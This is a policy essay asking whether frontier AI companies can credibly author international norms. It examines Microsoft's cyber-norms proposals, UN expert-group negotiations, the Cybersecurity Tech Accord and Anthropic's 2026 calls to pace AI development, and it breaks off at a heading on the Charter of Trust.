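# Can frontier AI companies credibly act as authors of international norms?

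## What an international norm is and how a company can write one

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states or other actors should behave, whether or not any law backs it. Governments write most of the norms that apply to governments, but since the 2010s technology companies have been trying to write some too. In February 2017 Microsoft's Brad Smith told a security conference in San Francisco that states should adopt a treaty protecting civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) sets out the proposal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for limits on how fast AI companies, including his own, improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies in democracies to coordinate with each other, and democratic governments to seek agreements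 with authoritarian ones.

Both companies wanted states to accept rules that a company had drawn up, and both had a commercial stake in the result. Whether such a company can credibly act as an author of international norms depends a good deal on what "norm", "author" and "credibly" mean.

### Norms, treaties and promises

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the definition of a norm that political scientists generally use: a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. "Appropriate" implies that actors ought to meet the standard, so those who depart from it tend to explain themselves, and researchers can study the explanations. The paper's example is the United States, which kept justifying its land mines in South Korea. It would have had no need to do so if no norm against mines had been forming. A norm can therefore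 exist while some states break it, and it can be weak or strong depending on how many actors share it.

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places treaties and national statutes at the "hard law" end of a scale, and guidelines, declarations and codes of conduct at the "soft law" end. A norm can fall anywhere on this scale.

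A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces, and companies can make one without asking any government. In April 2018, thirty-four companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. According to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, they promised, among other things, not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. Such a promise covers only the companies that sign it. It becomes a norm when people start to expect the same conduct from companies that never signed.

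A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade states to accept a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's model case is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to press for the first Geneva Convention. *Unpacking cyber norms* (Hurel Silva Dias and Lobato, 2018) argues that technology companies now play this role in cybersecurity. It uses Microsoft as its case, focusing on corporate diplomacy and lobbying.

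Finnemore and Sikkink explain the motives of most norm entrepreneurs, such as Dunant, by empathy, altruism or belief in an ideal. A company with shareholders has other motives as well. But Finnemore and Sikkink also say that many entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their own interests. The suffragists, for example, had to persuade women that the vote was in women's interest. A commercial motive therefore doesn't disqualify a company from being a norm entrepreneur, though it removes one of the usual reasons for trusting one.

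### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states. Once enough states have adopted the norm, a cascade begins in which they press the others to join. Those states do so because they want to conform, to look legitimate abroad and at home, or to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote.

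Norms spread at very different speeds. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to about forty-eight more in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines had about sixty state supporters in May 1997 and 124 by December. Finnemore and Sikkink infer from cases like these that a cascade rarely starts before a third of all states (about 64 of today's 193 UN members) have accepted the norm. They offer this as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will.

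It also matters which states adopt a norm first. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than support from a country that had never made or used them. The ban spread even though the United States stayed out. Petrova, who studied the campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions, goes further, arguing that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it.

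That finding may not carry over to AI. Tallberg and colleagues observed in 2023 that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe did most AI development. A limit on the most capable models would miss many of them if it left out either the United States or China, no matter how many other governments signed.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm promoter needs a platform, the ability to persuade and some states that adopt the norm early. The platform is an organisation to work from. Campaigners may build their own, as Greenpeace did, or use a standing body such as the UN or the World Bank, whose structure affects which norms it promotes. This effect is strong at the International Labour Organization, for instance, where business and labour sit alongside states.

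Campaigners can seldom coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it. They do this largely by describing a new problem so that it resembles one on which people already agree. An older ban on poison, for example, helped strengthen the ban on chemical weapons. Microsoft took the same approach when it used the name "Geneva Convention", as did Amodei when he compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

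Early adopters usually have to write a norm into international rules or organisations before it can spread widely. The United Nations has been the main place to do this for state conduct in cyberspace.

### How states made cyber norms at the UN

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly set up two kinds of negotiating body. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small committee of experts from 15 to 25 states, appointed by the Secretary-General with geographical balance in mind. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. Both work by consensus: all members must accept a text, so any one of them can block it. The General Assembly, where each state has a vote, then decides whether to welcome the result. The table draws on UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the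 UN's disarmament office, and on Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Introduction* (2026) to a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

| Body | Years | States taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE | 2004–2005 | 15 | No consensus |
| GGE | 2009–2010 | 15 | Consensus report |
| GGE | 2012–2013 | 15 | Consensus report: international law applies in cyberspace |
| GGE | 2014–2015 | 20 | Consensus report with 11 norms |
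| GGE | 2016–2017 | 25 | No consensus |
| GGE | 2019–2021 | 25 | Consensus report |
| OEWG | 2019–2021 | All members | Consensus report |
| OEWG | 2021–2025 | All members | Consensus report; permanent forum from 2026 |

The United States, Russia and China all agreed to the 11 norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three of them are prohibitions. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of their legal obligations. They should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity.

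The remaining eight ask states to do something:

- cooperate on stability and security
- weigh all the relevant information when an incident occurs, including how hard it is to say who was behind it
- exchange information and help prosecute terrorist and criminal uses
- respect human rights online, including privacy
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer other states' requests for help
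- keep the supply chain for digital products sound
- encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities

All 11 norms are voluntary, and the group added that norms do not seek to forbid anything international law otherwise permits. Still, in December 2015, within six months of the report, the General Assembly unanimously called on all UN members to be guided by it, though only twenty states had negotiated the text.

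The next group, which had 25 members, failed to reach consensus. It was still considering drafts on the last day, in June 2017, and agreed on none of them. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), members disagreed about a state's right to respond to another's wrongful acts, the right of self-defence, and the application of the laws of war. Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China rejected the wording on these points. Although they objected to the legal wording, the consensus rule meant that the whole draft was lost, including a part on putting the norms into practice.

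UNIDIR's *Existing and potential threats* (2026) recounts that the process then split into a new GGE and the first OEWG, which ran side by side. Between its formal sessions, the OEWG held a consultative meeting with industry, civil society and academia, which UNODA described as a new element. Companies could give their views but had no say in the outcome. The second OEWG held 11 sessions, in which states delivered 3,210 statements, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli describe it as a state-led process throughout.

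### What "author" can mean

An author, in the ordinary sense, drafts the text. Any company with good lawyers can do this, and several have. In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing advanced models alongside an essay by Amodei. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law. Drafting takes few resources and does not by itself bind anyone.

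Winning sponsors is much harder. Since a company has no seat in a GGE or an OEWG, a state has to introduce its idea there. The United Nations report on the failed group of 2016–2017 mentions contributions and proposals only from the group's members. Even governments can struggle to win support. Before the 2015 report, six states, including China and Russia, had proposed a code of conduct for information security. Both countries had experts in the group, but the code still got only one sentence in the report, which said the group "noted" it.

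A company can also follow a rule before anyone else has to, giving states a working example to copy. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step of his plan, alone if necessary, by giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same.

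Microsoft mostly could not take this route. It promised never to take part in an attack, but a software company cannot demonstrate what it is like for a government to give up attacking. Many of the rules now being discussed for AI apply to the companies themselves, so they can try them first. They lose that advantage at the last step of Amodei's plan, where the parties are governments.

### What "credible" can mean

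Calling a company credible can mean that states believe its claims that the danger is real, that the proposed rule would reduce it, and that the company will do what it promises. It can also mean that states accept the company's right to propose rules at all. People often confuse the two, but a company can be credible in one sense without being credible in the other.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, and he calls the three parts of the plan potentially good ideas. He still considers it a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. More proof of Amodei's sincerity would therefore not change his view.

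Conversely, a participant can have a formal role without being credible. The structure of the International Labour Organisation gives employers a place, which they keep whether or not governments believe them.

A company can address disbelief by publishing evidence, letting outsiders check its work, or making a sacrifice that an insincere company would avoid. But others have to grant it standing, which comes in degrees. For example, a government may be glad to receive a company's draft while insisting that officials decide what to keep.

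### What happens to a proposal, and who caused it

States can respond to a proposal in four ways. They adopt it when they accept its substance, as the General Assembly did with the 2015 norms. They partly adopt it when they accept some of it in their own words, for example when a company asks for a binding duty and gets a voluntary recommendation. They ignore it when they do not take it up. The six-state code of conduct came close to that in 2015, when it received a polite mention that committed no one to it. They reject it when they openly refuse it, as happened with the three legal points in 2017.

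Any such verdict needs a date and a list of the states it covers. A proposal that governments ignored in one negotiation may return in the next. A statute in one country is a success for the company that suggested it, but it is not yet an international norm. Finnemore and Sikkink point out, however, that many international norms started as domestic ones.

An adopted rule that resembles a company's proposal is also weaker evidence of the company's influence than it looks, because the company may have borrowed from governments first. Microsoft's 2017 appeal quotes the 2015 UN expert report and asks governments to make the report's norms binding. A later state text protecting critical infrastructure could therefore match Microsoft's wording because both drew on the same paragraph of that report.

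There may also be a common source. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, relays the observation that the US government had been promoting that year's norms, and adds that the GGE's report reuses language from earlier UN documents. An American company and a UN committee could both repeat State Department positions without having read each other's work. People who face the same problem also sometimes arrive at the same answer independently.

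Scholars of norms usually deal with this by process tracing, following a norm back step by step through the documents and decisions that produced it. Useful evidence for a company's claim to authorship would be a draft that predates the states' own, a known channel by which it reached the negotiators, and an idea or phrase that no earlier official text contains. The best evidence would be a negotiator's account of where the wording came from. A company could still be the source if the final wording differs from its own, because diplomats rewrite what they borrow, and an idea introduced through a friendly delegation will appear in the record under that state's name.

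## Microsoft's proposals for rules on state cyberattacks

Microsoft published general principles for cyber norms in 2013 and six specific norms for states in 2014, and called for a treaty in 2017. Governments were drafting their own rules in the same years, so comparing dates and wording helps to show which ideas states could have taken from Microsoft and which Microsoft took from states.

### The six norms of December 2014

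Microsoft's *Five Principles for Shaping CyberSecurity Norms* (2013) set out only broad aims, which Hurel Silva Dias and Lobato list as harmonised laws and standards, lower risk, transparency, collaboration and proportionality.

A year later, *International Cybersecurity Norms* (McKay, Neutze and colleagues, 2014) proposed six specific norms on Microsoft's behalf. The company launched the paper on 3 December 2014 at a Berlin summit of the EastWest Institute, an international security think tank. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador who chaired the Munich Security Conference, wrote the foreword.

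McKay and colleagues assumed that governments would build cyber weapons. They wanted to limit the harm, especially from operations that fall short of war. They judged an operation by how precisely the attacker could aim it, how well the attacker could control its consequences, and whether others could reuse the weapon. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran, shows why control matters. It had one target but spread to over 100,000 systems in more than 100 countries.

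The first norm would bar states from planting deliberate flaws, or backdoors, in commercial products or otherwise undermining public trust in them. McKay and colleagues argued that a state can spend far more on breaking into a product than a company can reasonably spend on protecting it. A flaw in mass-market software also exposes everyone who uses it, including people the state has no interest in, while a flaw in software built for a single military agency exposes far fewer people. This distinction suited Microsoft, which sells mass-market software.

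The second norm deals with vulnerabilities, the accidental flaws that attackers exploit. A government that discovers one can tell the manufacturer, which then fixes it for everybody, or keep it secret for its own spies to use. Microsoft wanted every state to have a clear policy that strongly favoured telling the manufacturer over stockpiling, buying, selling or exploiting flaws.

The White House had already published a partly similar approach in April 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. It said disclosing vulnerabilities was in the national interest in most cases, but reserved the right to keep some for intelligence work. McKay and colleagues recommended that other governments publish similar policies.

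Under the third norm, states would show restraint in developing cyber weapons, and any they did build would be limited, precise and impossible for others to reuse. Under the fourth, they would stop such weapons from spreading, using intelligence, law enforcement and financial sanctions against those who break the rules. Under the fifth, they would limit their offensive operations to avoid a "mass event", meaning an attack whose effects are out of all proportion to its purpose. McKay and colleagues took this reasoning from the law of war, under which harm to civilians must be proportionate to the expected military advantage.

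Under the sixth norm, states would help private companies detect attacks and recover from them, and would leave emergency response teams alone. McKay and colleagues compared interfering with these teams to attacking medical staff at a military hospital. They conceded that there was no evidence that any government had interfered with a company's recovery from a severe attack.

Microsoft thought that a good norm should be practicable, reduce the risk of conflict, build on existing ways of managing risk and change behaviour in a way that others can observe. Changes in behaviour under the norm on cyber weapons are hard to observe because states develop these weapons in secret. A published policy on vulnerabilities is easier to observe, although outsiders still can't see how many flaws a government keeps secret.

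McKay and colleagues at Microsoft wanted companies, academics and civil society to help develop norms, but wrote that making law and adopting treaties should remain up to governments.

### What the UN accepted

The UN had already set up the expert group (GGE) that would write the 11 norms when Microsoft published its six. The covering letter to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015) is dated 26 June 2015, nearly seven months after the launch in Berlin, so the experts had time to read Microsoft's paper. The table pairs each proposal with the nearest UN norm and shows what happened to that norm in the two UN reports of 2021, one from the expert group and one from the open-ended group (OEWG).

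| Microsoft, December 2014 | Nearest UN norm, June 2015 | UN reports of 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not plant flaws in commercial products | Take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain; seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions | Norm kept, with guidance on prohibiting hidden functions | Partly adopted |
| Report vulnerabilities to vendors instead of stockpiling, buying, selling or exploiting them | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities; share information on remedies | Norm kept, with guidance on frameworks for handling vulnerabilities | Partly adopted |
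| Show restraint in developing cyber weapons; keep them limited, precise and not reusable | None | None | Ignored |
| Commit to non-proliferation of cyber weapons | Seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and techniques | Norm kept | Partly adopted |
| Limit offensive operations to avoid a mass event | Do not damage critical infrastructure in violation of legal obligations | Norm kept | Partly adopted |
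| Help companies respond to attacks; do not interfere with response teams | Answer other states' requests for help; do not harm their response teams | Norm kept | Partly adopted |

The UN versions are mostly weaker than Microsoft's where Microsoft's would have restricted a state's own spies and soldiers. ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report of the Group* (2021) reproduces the UN wording on the supply chain, under which states should take "reasonable steps" so that users can have confidence in products, and should "seek to prevent" harmful hidden functions. Microsoft had asked states not to insert such functions. The UN wording arguably covers a government's own agencies, but it doesn't mention them.

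On vulnerabilities, the UN and Microsoft norms differ more. The UN norm allows a state to encourage researchers to report the flaws they find while its intelligence service keeps a private stock, a practice Microsoft wrote its norm largely to prevent. The 2021 expert report moved somewhat closer to Microsoft's position by suggesting that states consider legal frameworks for deciding how to handle vulnerabilities. Like the rest of the guidance, this was voluntary.

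On mass events, the UN norm protects only critical infrastructure, but a runaway attack could damage other things too. Elsewhere in its report, the UN group also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable". These principles come from the law of war and are far older than Microsoft's paper, so the company cannot claim authorship of them.

The UN norm on response teams protects the authorised teams of another *state*, and help is also between states. Microsoft had wanted governments to help companies, and had asked for private response staff and their technical systems to be protected.

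Microsoft published before the UN experts reported, but others were making similar proposals. *From Articulation to Implementation*, a later Microsoft paper (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016), lists six sets of government proposals from December 2013 onwards. One is the code of conduct backed by China and Russia, which also called for a secure supply chain. Its January 2015 version updated a 2011 text that had covered supply-chain security and the proliferation of "information weapons" before Microsoft's proposals did.

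The norm on response teams also bars states from using their own teams for malicious activity. Microsoft's 2014 text lacks this point, but according to Charney and colleagues, the US government's proposals of May 2015 included it. The American text is therefore the closer match, which suggests it was the source, though the experts could have started from Microsoft's text and added the point themselves. An American source would also fit the observation, relayed by Grigsby, that the US government had been promoting that year's norms.

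The influence of another proposal from outside government is easier to trace. *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* (Eggenschwiler, 2020), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes how the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders proposed a norm protecting the "public core of the internet", meaning its main protocols and infrastructure. That unusual phrase later appeared in the report of an international commission and in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. No comparable phrase from Microsoft's six norms reappears in the UN text. Microsoft was one of several parties asking for similar things before June 2015, and the published record does not show that the experts worked from its draft.

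### From norms to a treaty

A year after the UN report, Charney and colleagues divided norms into three groups. Offensive norms require states to refrain from actions such as attacking critical infrastructure. Defensive norms require states and companies to work together, for instance by sharing information about attacks. Industry norms apply to companies. Charney and colleagues wrote that people often asked whether Microsoft would accept rules itself, and they answered yes.

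Most of the industry norms mirror the norms for states. States should not insert backdoors in products, and companies should not allow them to. States should report vulnerabilities, while companies should follow agreed procedures for disclosing them and should not trade in vulnerabilities for use in attacks. Charney and colleagues reasoned that, with paired rules, secretly weakening a product would require misconduct by both a state and a company, each of which has a reason to refuse.

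Two rules had no counterpart. The norm on mass events applied only to states, since only they could cause such events, and the duty to issue security updates to every customer, whoever was attacking, applied only to companies. The paper also allowed for an exception for companies that work for a single government, and perhaps help it build weapons, which "may be beyond the purview of these norms".

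Charney and colleagues saw "great risk in moving hastily" to new law and wanted states to try norms out before making them binding. Eight months later, in February 2017, Brad Smith asked for a binding convention. McKay and colleagues had already hoped in 2014 that norms would become law, so Smith's proposal mainly changed the timetable. In his speech, Smith pointed to the growing range of targets, citing North Korea's attack on Sony in 2014, the theft of companies' intellectual property and, in 2016, hacking connected to elections.

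Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* has ten clauses. The last six repeat the norms of 2014 in the same order, with small additions. States would promise not to *require* backdoors, for example, as well as not to insert them, and would keep their cyber weapons under secure control. The first four clauses have no direct counterpart among the six norms:

- States would not attack systems on which citizens' safety depends, such as hospitals and electricity companies. Government proposals of 2015, including the UN norms, already covered critical infrastructure.
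- States would not attack systems whose loss could damage the global economy or cause major disruption elsewhere. Microsoft's examples were financial transactions and cloud services, a business in which it was itself a large supplier.
- States would not hack the accounts of journalists or of private citizens involved in elections. This clause followed the events of 2016 and had no close parallel among the UN norms.
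- States would not steal companies' intellectual property to give other companies an advantage. The United States and China had agreed on this in September 2015, and the G20 had followed in November.

Microsoft openly acknowledged the UN, US–China and G20 texts. Its claim to originality on these points rested on wanting to make the rules binding and combining them with its own older proposals. Smith also suggested a quicker route alongside the treaty, a bilateral agreement between the United States and Russia to ban state hacking of civilian economic and political infrastructure.

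In return, the technology industry would become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland". Companies would protect customers everywhere and never help attack them, a policy Smith summed up as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". In November 2017, he took the proposal to the UN in Geneva and said companies should pledge not to help any government attack anyone (CyberScoop, 2017). He compared their role to that of medics and volunteers. The following year, companies signed a version of this pledge in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord.

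### An atomic energy agency for cyberattacks

A ban on state attacks has little force if nobody can tell who attacked. Charney and colleagues thought investigators could often identify the attacker. They can compare an attack's methods and leftover code with those of earlier attacks, or ask who would have the motive and specialised knowledge to attack the target. Stuxnet's designers, for instance, needed to understand uranium enrichment as well as computer networks.

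The second difficulty Charney and colleagues saw was that victims who know who attacked them may prefer to keep quiet. A government may want to keep watching the intruder or to hide how it detected the attack. A company may be selling products to the state that attacked it and could lose business by accusing it.

Microsoft proposed an international body that would routinely examine cyberattacks. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would study the evidence and write an analysis, which other experts would review. At first, the body would take on only serious cases, such as the theft of trade secrets or attacks on critical infrastructure and mass-market products. Its staff and leadership would come from many regions,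 and would include people from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, to make the body acceptable around the world.

This last condition could have worked against the body's purpose. The permanent members include the United States, Russia and China, all of which conduct offensive cyber operations. Charney and colleagues also admired the IAEA board's habit of deciding by consensus. If the new body had included these states and decided by consensus, an accused power might have been able to hold up the finding against it.

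In 2016, Microsoft proposed that the body publish its findings in some cases. By 2017, Smith wanted it to publicly share the evidence that a specific country was responsible for an attack, so that states would know their attacks would be exposed. He admitted that the comparison with the IAEA was imperfect.

Sheikh-Khalil explains in *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a 2017 legal commentary, that states can hide hacking facilities, and their links to hackers, much more easily than nuclear plants. An inspector would also struggle to get permission to enter a government's computer systems. These problems would matter less for a body that relied mainly on evidence from victims, much of which companies hold. Microsoft, for example, said in 2017 that its data centres were connected to more than a billion devices. But technical traces from victims may not be enough to link hackers to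 a government, and making that link often depends on secret intelligence.

Governments were unlikely to hand over such intelligence. Morvicová's *Regulation of Cybersecurity*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, reports the objection that revealing evidence can ruin its source. A body that included company staff would also give those companies a new kind of access to state secrets.

The attribution body counts among the proposals that governments ignored, since no group of states created it. In September 2019, Microsoft, Mastercard, the Hewlett Foundation and other partners launched the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which helps victims of cyberattacks and analyses incidents. Eggenschwiler writes that this fulfilled Smith's idea of an attribution organisation, which seems too generous because the institute is private. Charney and colleagues had planned to include government experts and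 representatives of the major powers because they thought states would not otherwise accept the findings.

### How governments answered

The Netherlands gave one of the few direct official replies on record when its ambassador in Geneva, Monique van Daalen, spoke in November 2017 on a panel that a Microsoft director moderated. According to Digital Watch's *The proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), she expressed appreciation for Microsoft's efforts but warned that the name could lead some people to think the 1949 convention no longer applied, and that debating a new convention would be cumbersome. Laurent Gisel, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more favourable. In Digital Watch's summary, the Red Cross backed Microsoft's proposal for international law.

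For Denmark, Morvicová relies on a 2017 report by Jacobsen that was intended to represent the country's view. Jacobsen considered a convention too ambitious because states already had the UN norms, the major powers disagreed about how to regulate cyberspace, and agreement among 193 countries would be much harder than continuing the existing work. States also did not want to give up useful tools, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities to catch criminals or conduct espionage. This last objection was to the substance of the treaty, specifically its clause on vulnerabilities, so a better name or a smaller meeting would not have answered it.

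According to Lété and Chase, whose 2018 study Morvicová cites, Western governments also worried that opening negotiations on a convention would give Russia and China a chance to introduce their own proposals on "information security". Western governments feared that these would justify government control over speech and access to information. So even a government that liked all ten of Microsoft's clauses had a reason not to propose them, because the final text might be different.

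Morvicová's chapter on reactions to the proposals cites no direct reply from the United States, Russia or China. The United States did join the other G7 countries in an April 2017 declaration on state behaviour in cyberspace. Smith (2017) called the declaration "an encouraging step forward" towards the convention, under a headline about growing consensus on the need for a treaty. But the declaration supported voluntary norms, which governments could favour without wanting a treaty.

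Hurel Silva Dias and Lobato found the same hesitation more generally. Governments pointed to the many initiatives that already existed and struggled to see what a Digital Geneva Convention would add. No state formally proposed it at the UN. Most governments ignored the proposed treaty rather than rejecting it, and the officials who criticized it did so politely.

Microsoft turned towards voluntary measures, having already accepted in its convention paper that they might come first. On 1 December 2017, it described norms as "a valid and timely option" for making progress towards the treaty, according to a list of its posts, *digital geneva convention*. The following year, it worked with France on the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration supported by dozens of governments.

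### The legal objections

Smith argued that the law had a gap because the Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in wartime, but states had begun to attack civilians in peacetime. Jeutner (2019), in *The Digital Geneva Convention*, welcomed the proposal as a contribution to the debate but thought it wrongly portrayed cyberspace as unregulated. He pointed to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of legal experts explains how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

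Other lawyers objected to naming the proposal after the Geneva Convention. Minárik and van der Meij (quoted in Eggenschwiler) called the idea "both legally confusing and politically unrealistic", because the Fourth Geneva Convention governs armed conflict and states already have peacetime rules to obey. Kilovaty (cited in Morvicová) noted that human rights law applies in both peace and war and would be a more natural starting point.

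Microsoft had acknowledged that international law applies online. Charney and colleagues wrote in 2016 that governments had accepted this, but they considered such law static and not necessarily suited to new situations. The convention would build on the 2015 UN norms and make them binding. The disagreement was therefore about whether specific binding rules would add anything to the general ones.

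Whether a treaty would have added anything to existing rules depends on the clause. Governments could reasonably say that they had already dealt with attacks on critical infrastructure, at least in principle. General international law gives much less guidance on whether a government may keep a software vulnerability secret, so a treaty would have added something there. The *Tallinn Manual* does not settle matters either, because experts wrote it, not states. Eggenschwiler found that states had been hesitant to subscribe to its rules, preferring to keep some room for manoeuvre.

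Lété and Chase feared that negotiating a new treaty could even weaken existing law, because some states could then claim that the old rules had never covered cyberspace. That would undo the UN experts' agreement that they did. This fear became more plausible four months after Smith's speech, when the expert group collapsed over such legal questions. Sheikh-Khalil, by contrast, treated existing texts, including the UN norms and the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, as the legal foundation for a new convention. But Sheikh-Khalil also reported concern that authoritarian governments would write loopholes into a treaty to legitimise censorship.

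Critics also questioned the comparison with the Red Cross. Jeutner pointed out that technology companies seek profit and are not neutral. The states party to the Geneva Conventions have agreed to give the Red Cross a role, and no state had given Microsoft anything similar.

Microsoft answered that a company could be neutral, whatever its motives, if it defended every customer and attacked none. Its undated policy paper *International cybersecurity norms* even presents profit as a reason to do so, since a company that sells to the whole world must protect all its customers to succeed. This is a fair reply about defence, but it works less well for naming attackers, because Charney and colleagues had themselves warned that a company might keep quiet about an attack by one of its customers. Another problem is whether Microsoft could remain neutral towards the US government, and its later record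 is relevant here.

Jacobsen objected instead that the convention treated states as the only culprits. It left out companies that neglect basic security and the vulnerabilities that the industry itself creates. Microsoft could point to its 2016 industry norms, in which it accepted duties to disclose flaws and issue updates. But these were voluntary, while the duties it wanted for governments would have been binding.

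### How researchers judged the campaign

Hurel Silva Dias and Lobato compared Microsoft with other companies that promote norms. These companies usually change their own conduct first, then try to persuade their competitors to do the same, often to avoid regulation. Microsoft did some of this, but it also tried to change the behaviour of states, as campaigning organisations do, and set up a diplomacy team to do so.

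The two researchers see a tension in this role because governments readily accept Microsoft's authority on technical matters but are much less willing to treat a company as a participant in diplomacy. They conclude that the case shows a slowly growing opportunity for companies more than a successful norm. Even if states never adopt the convention, other companies could follow the precedent.

Eggenschwiler's thesis was more positive. It rates nine non-state actors, including three companies, on their output, the commitments they obtained from others and their wider impact. Microsoft scores "high" on all three measures. It had produced many proposals, gathered commitments from companies and governments, gained access to senior officials and kept the discussion going after the UN experts failed to agree in 2017.

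These ratings do not measure whether states accepted Microsoft's rules. The evidence for impact includes a 2020 survey in which 75 percent of respondents trusted Microsoft with their data, compared with 69 percent for Google and 41 percent for Facebook. Eggenschwiler admits it is hard to prove that the norms campaign caused this. The thesis also gives the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* only a "medium" for outcome and impact, partly because states were reluctant to rely on their rules. States were at least as reluctant about the Digital Geneva Convention. Microsoft's high ratings reflect its whole programme, above all the Paris Call, and are weak evidence of how states received the proposed treaty.

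Eggenschwiler reports that Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez place Microsoft's work on norms at least partly in the context of PRISM, the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The disclosures linked Microsoft to the National Security Agency and damaged its customers' trust. On this reading, they help explain why the first of the six norms, published the following year, was about governments undermining trust in commercial products. Gorwa and Peez also warn against portraying technology companies and states as equal partners. They argue that even a non-binding initiative can shift some responsibility from elected officials to company representatives.

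## Company pledges and the Paris Call

No state proposed Microsoft's treaty, but companies could still try to spread rules without a treaty. They could bind themselves through a public pledge or help a government with a text that it would present as its own. Companies did both in 2018. Siemens and its partners signed the Charter of Trust in February, Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in April, and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November.

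### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection* (2018), a press release from the launch, lists four commitments:

- defend all customers everywhere, whatever the motive for an attack
- refuse to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", and protect products from tampering at every stage from design to distribution
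- help users and developers to defend themselves
- work with each other and with researchers, for example by sharing information about threats

The companies conceded in the same release that they might already have been following some or all of these principles, so a signature alone was not evidence that a company had changed anything.

Facebook, Cisco, Oracle, Nokia and Dell were among the first 34 signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. According to the World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018), Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Twitter did not sign, and neither did any company from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The accord had grown to 162 signatories by November 2024, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. It reports 150 signatories for 2026, twelve fewer. North American companies make up 60 percent of the 150, and Asia-Pacific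 companies only 5 percent.

The companies promised in 2018 to report publicly on their progress, as the National Law Review's *Tech & Security Companies Sign Cybersecurity Tech Accord* (2018) notes. They announced no other check on their conduct. Neither the group's current summary of its commitments nor its 2026 annual report mentions inspections, a complaints procedure or a penalty for breaking the pledge.

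SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Tech Accord* immediately criticized the accord for lacking defined deliverables and any means of enforcement. One security executive dismissed the first two commitments as obvious, though he thought the fourth might help companies in different sectors share information. Another expected more from the EU's new data protection law, which carries fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue. Smith replied that it was fair to "judge us by what we do in the months and years ahead".

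The best evidence of what the companies did concerns software vulnerabilities. In 2019, each signatory agreed to work towards a policy for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them. By about 2021, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord counted 100 companies with such a policy, two-thirds of its members at the time. Outsiders can check this because companies publish these policies. But the count does not show how many companies already had a policy when they signed, or how well the companies follow their policies.

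The promise not to help with attacks is much harder to check, because a company that broke it would keep quiet, and so would the government it had helped. The wording also rules out only attacks on the innocent, so a company may still help attack criminals. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord made this explicit in August 2026. It opposed private retaliation against hackers, but distinguished this from disruption that a government leads under clear legal authority, which "may include lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". That position is reasonable, but it allows more than Smith's "zero percent offense".

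It was also unclear in 2018 what signatories would do if their own government asked for help. According to SecurityWeek, when someone asked Smith whether signatories would go against the American, British or Australian government, he instead talked about North Korea's WannaCry attack and the NotPetya attack on Ukraine.

### The Charter of Trust

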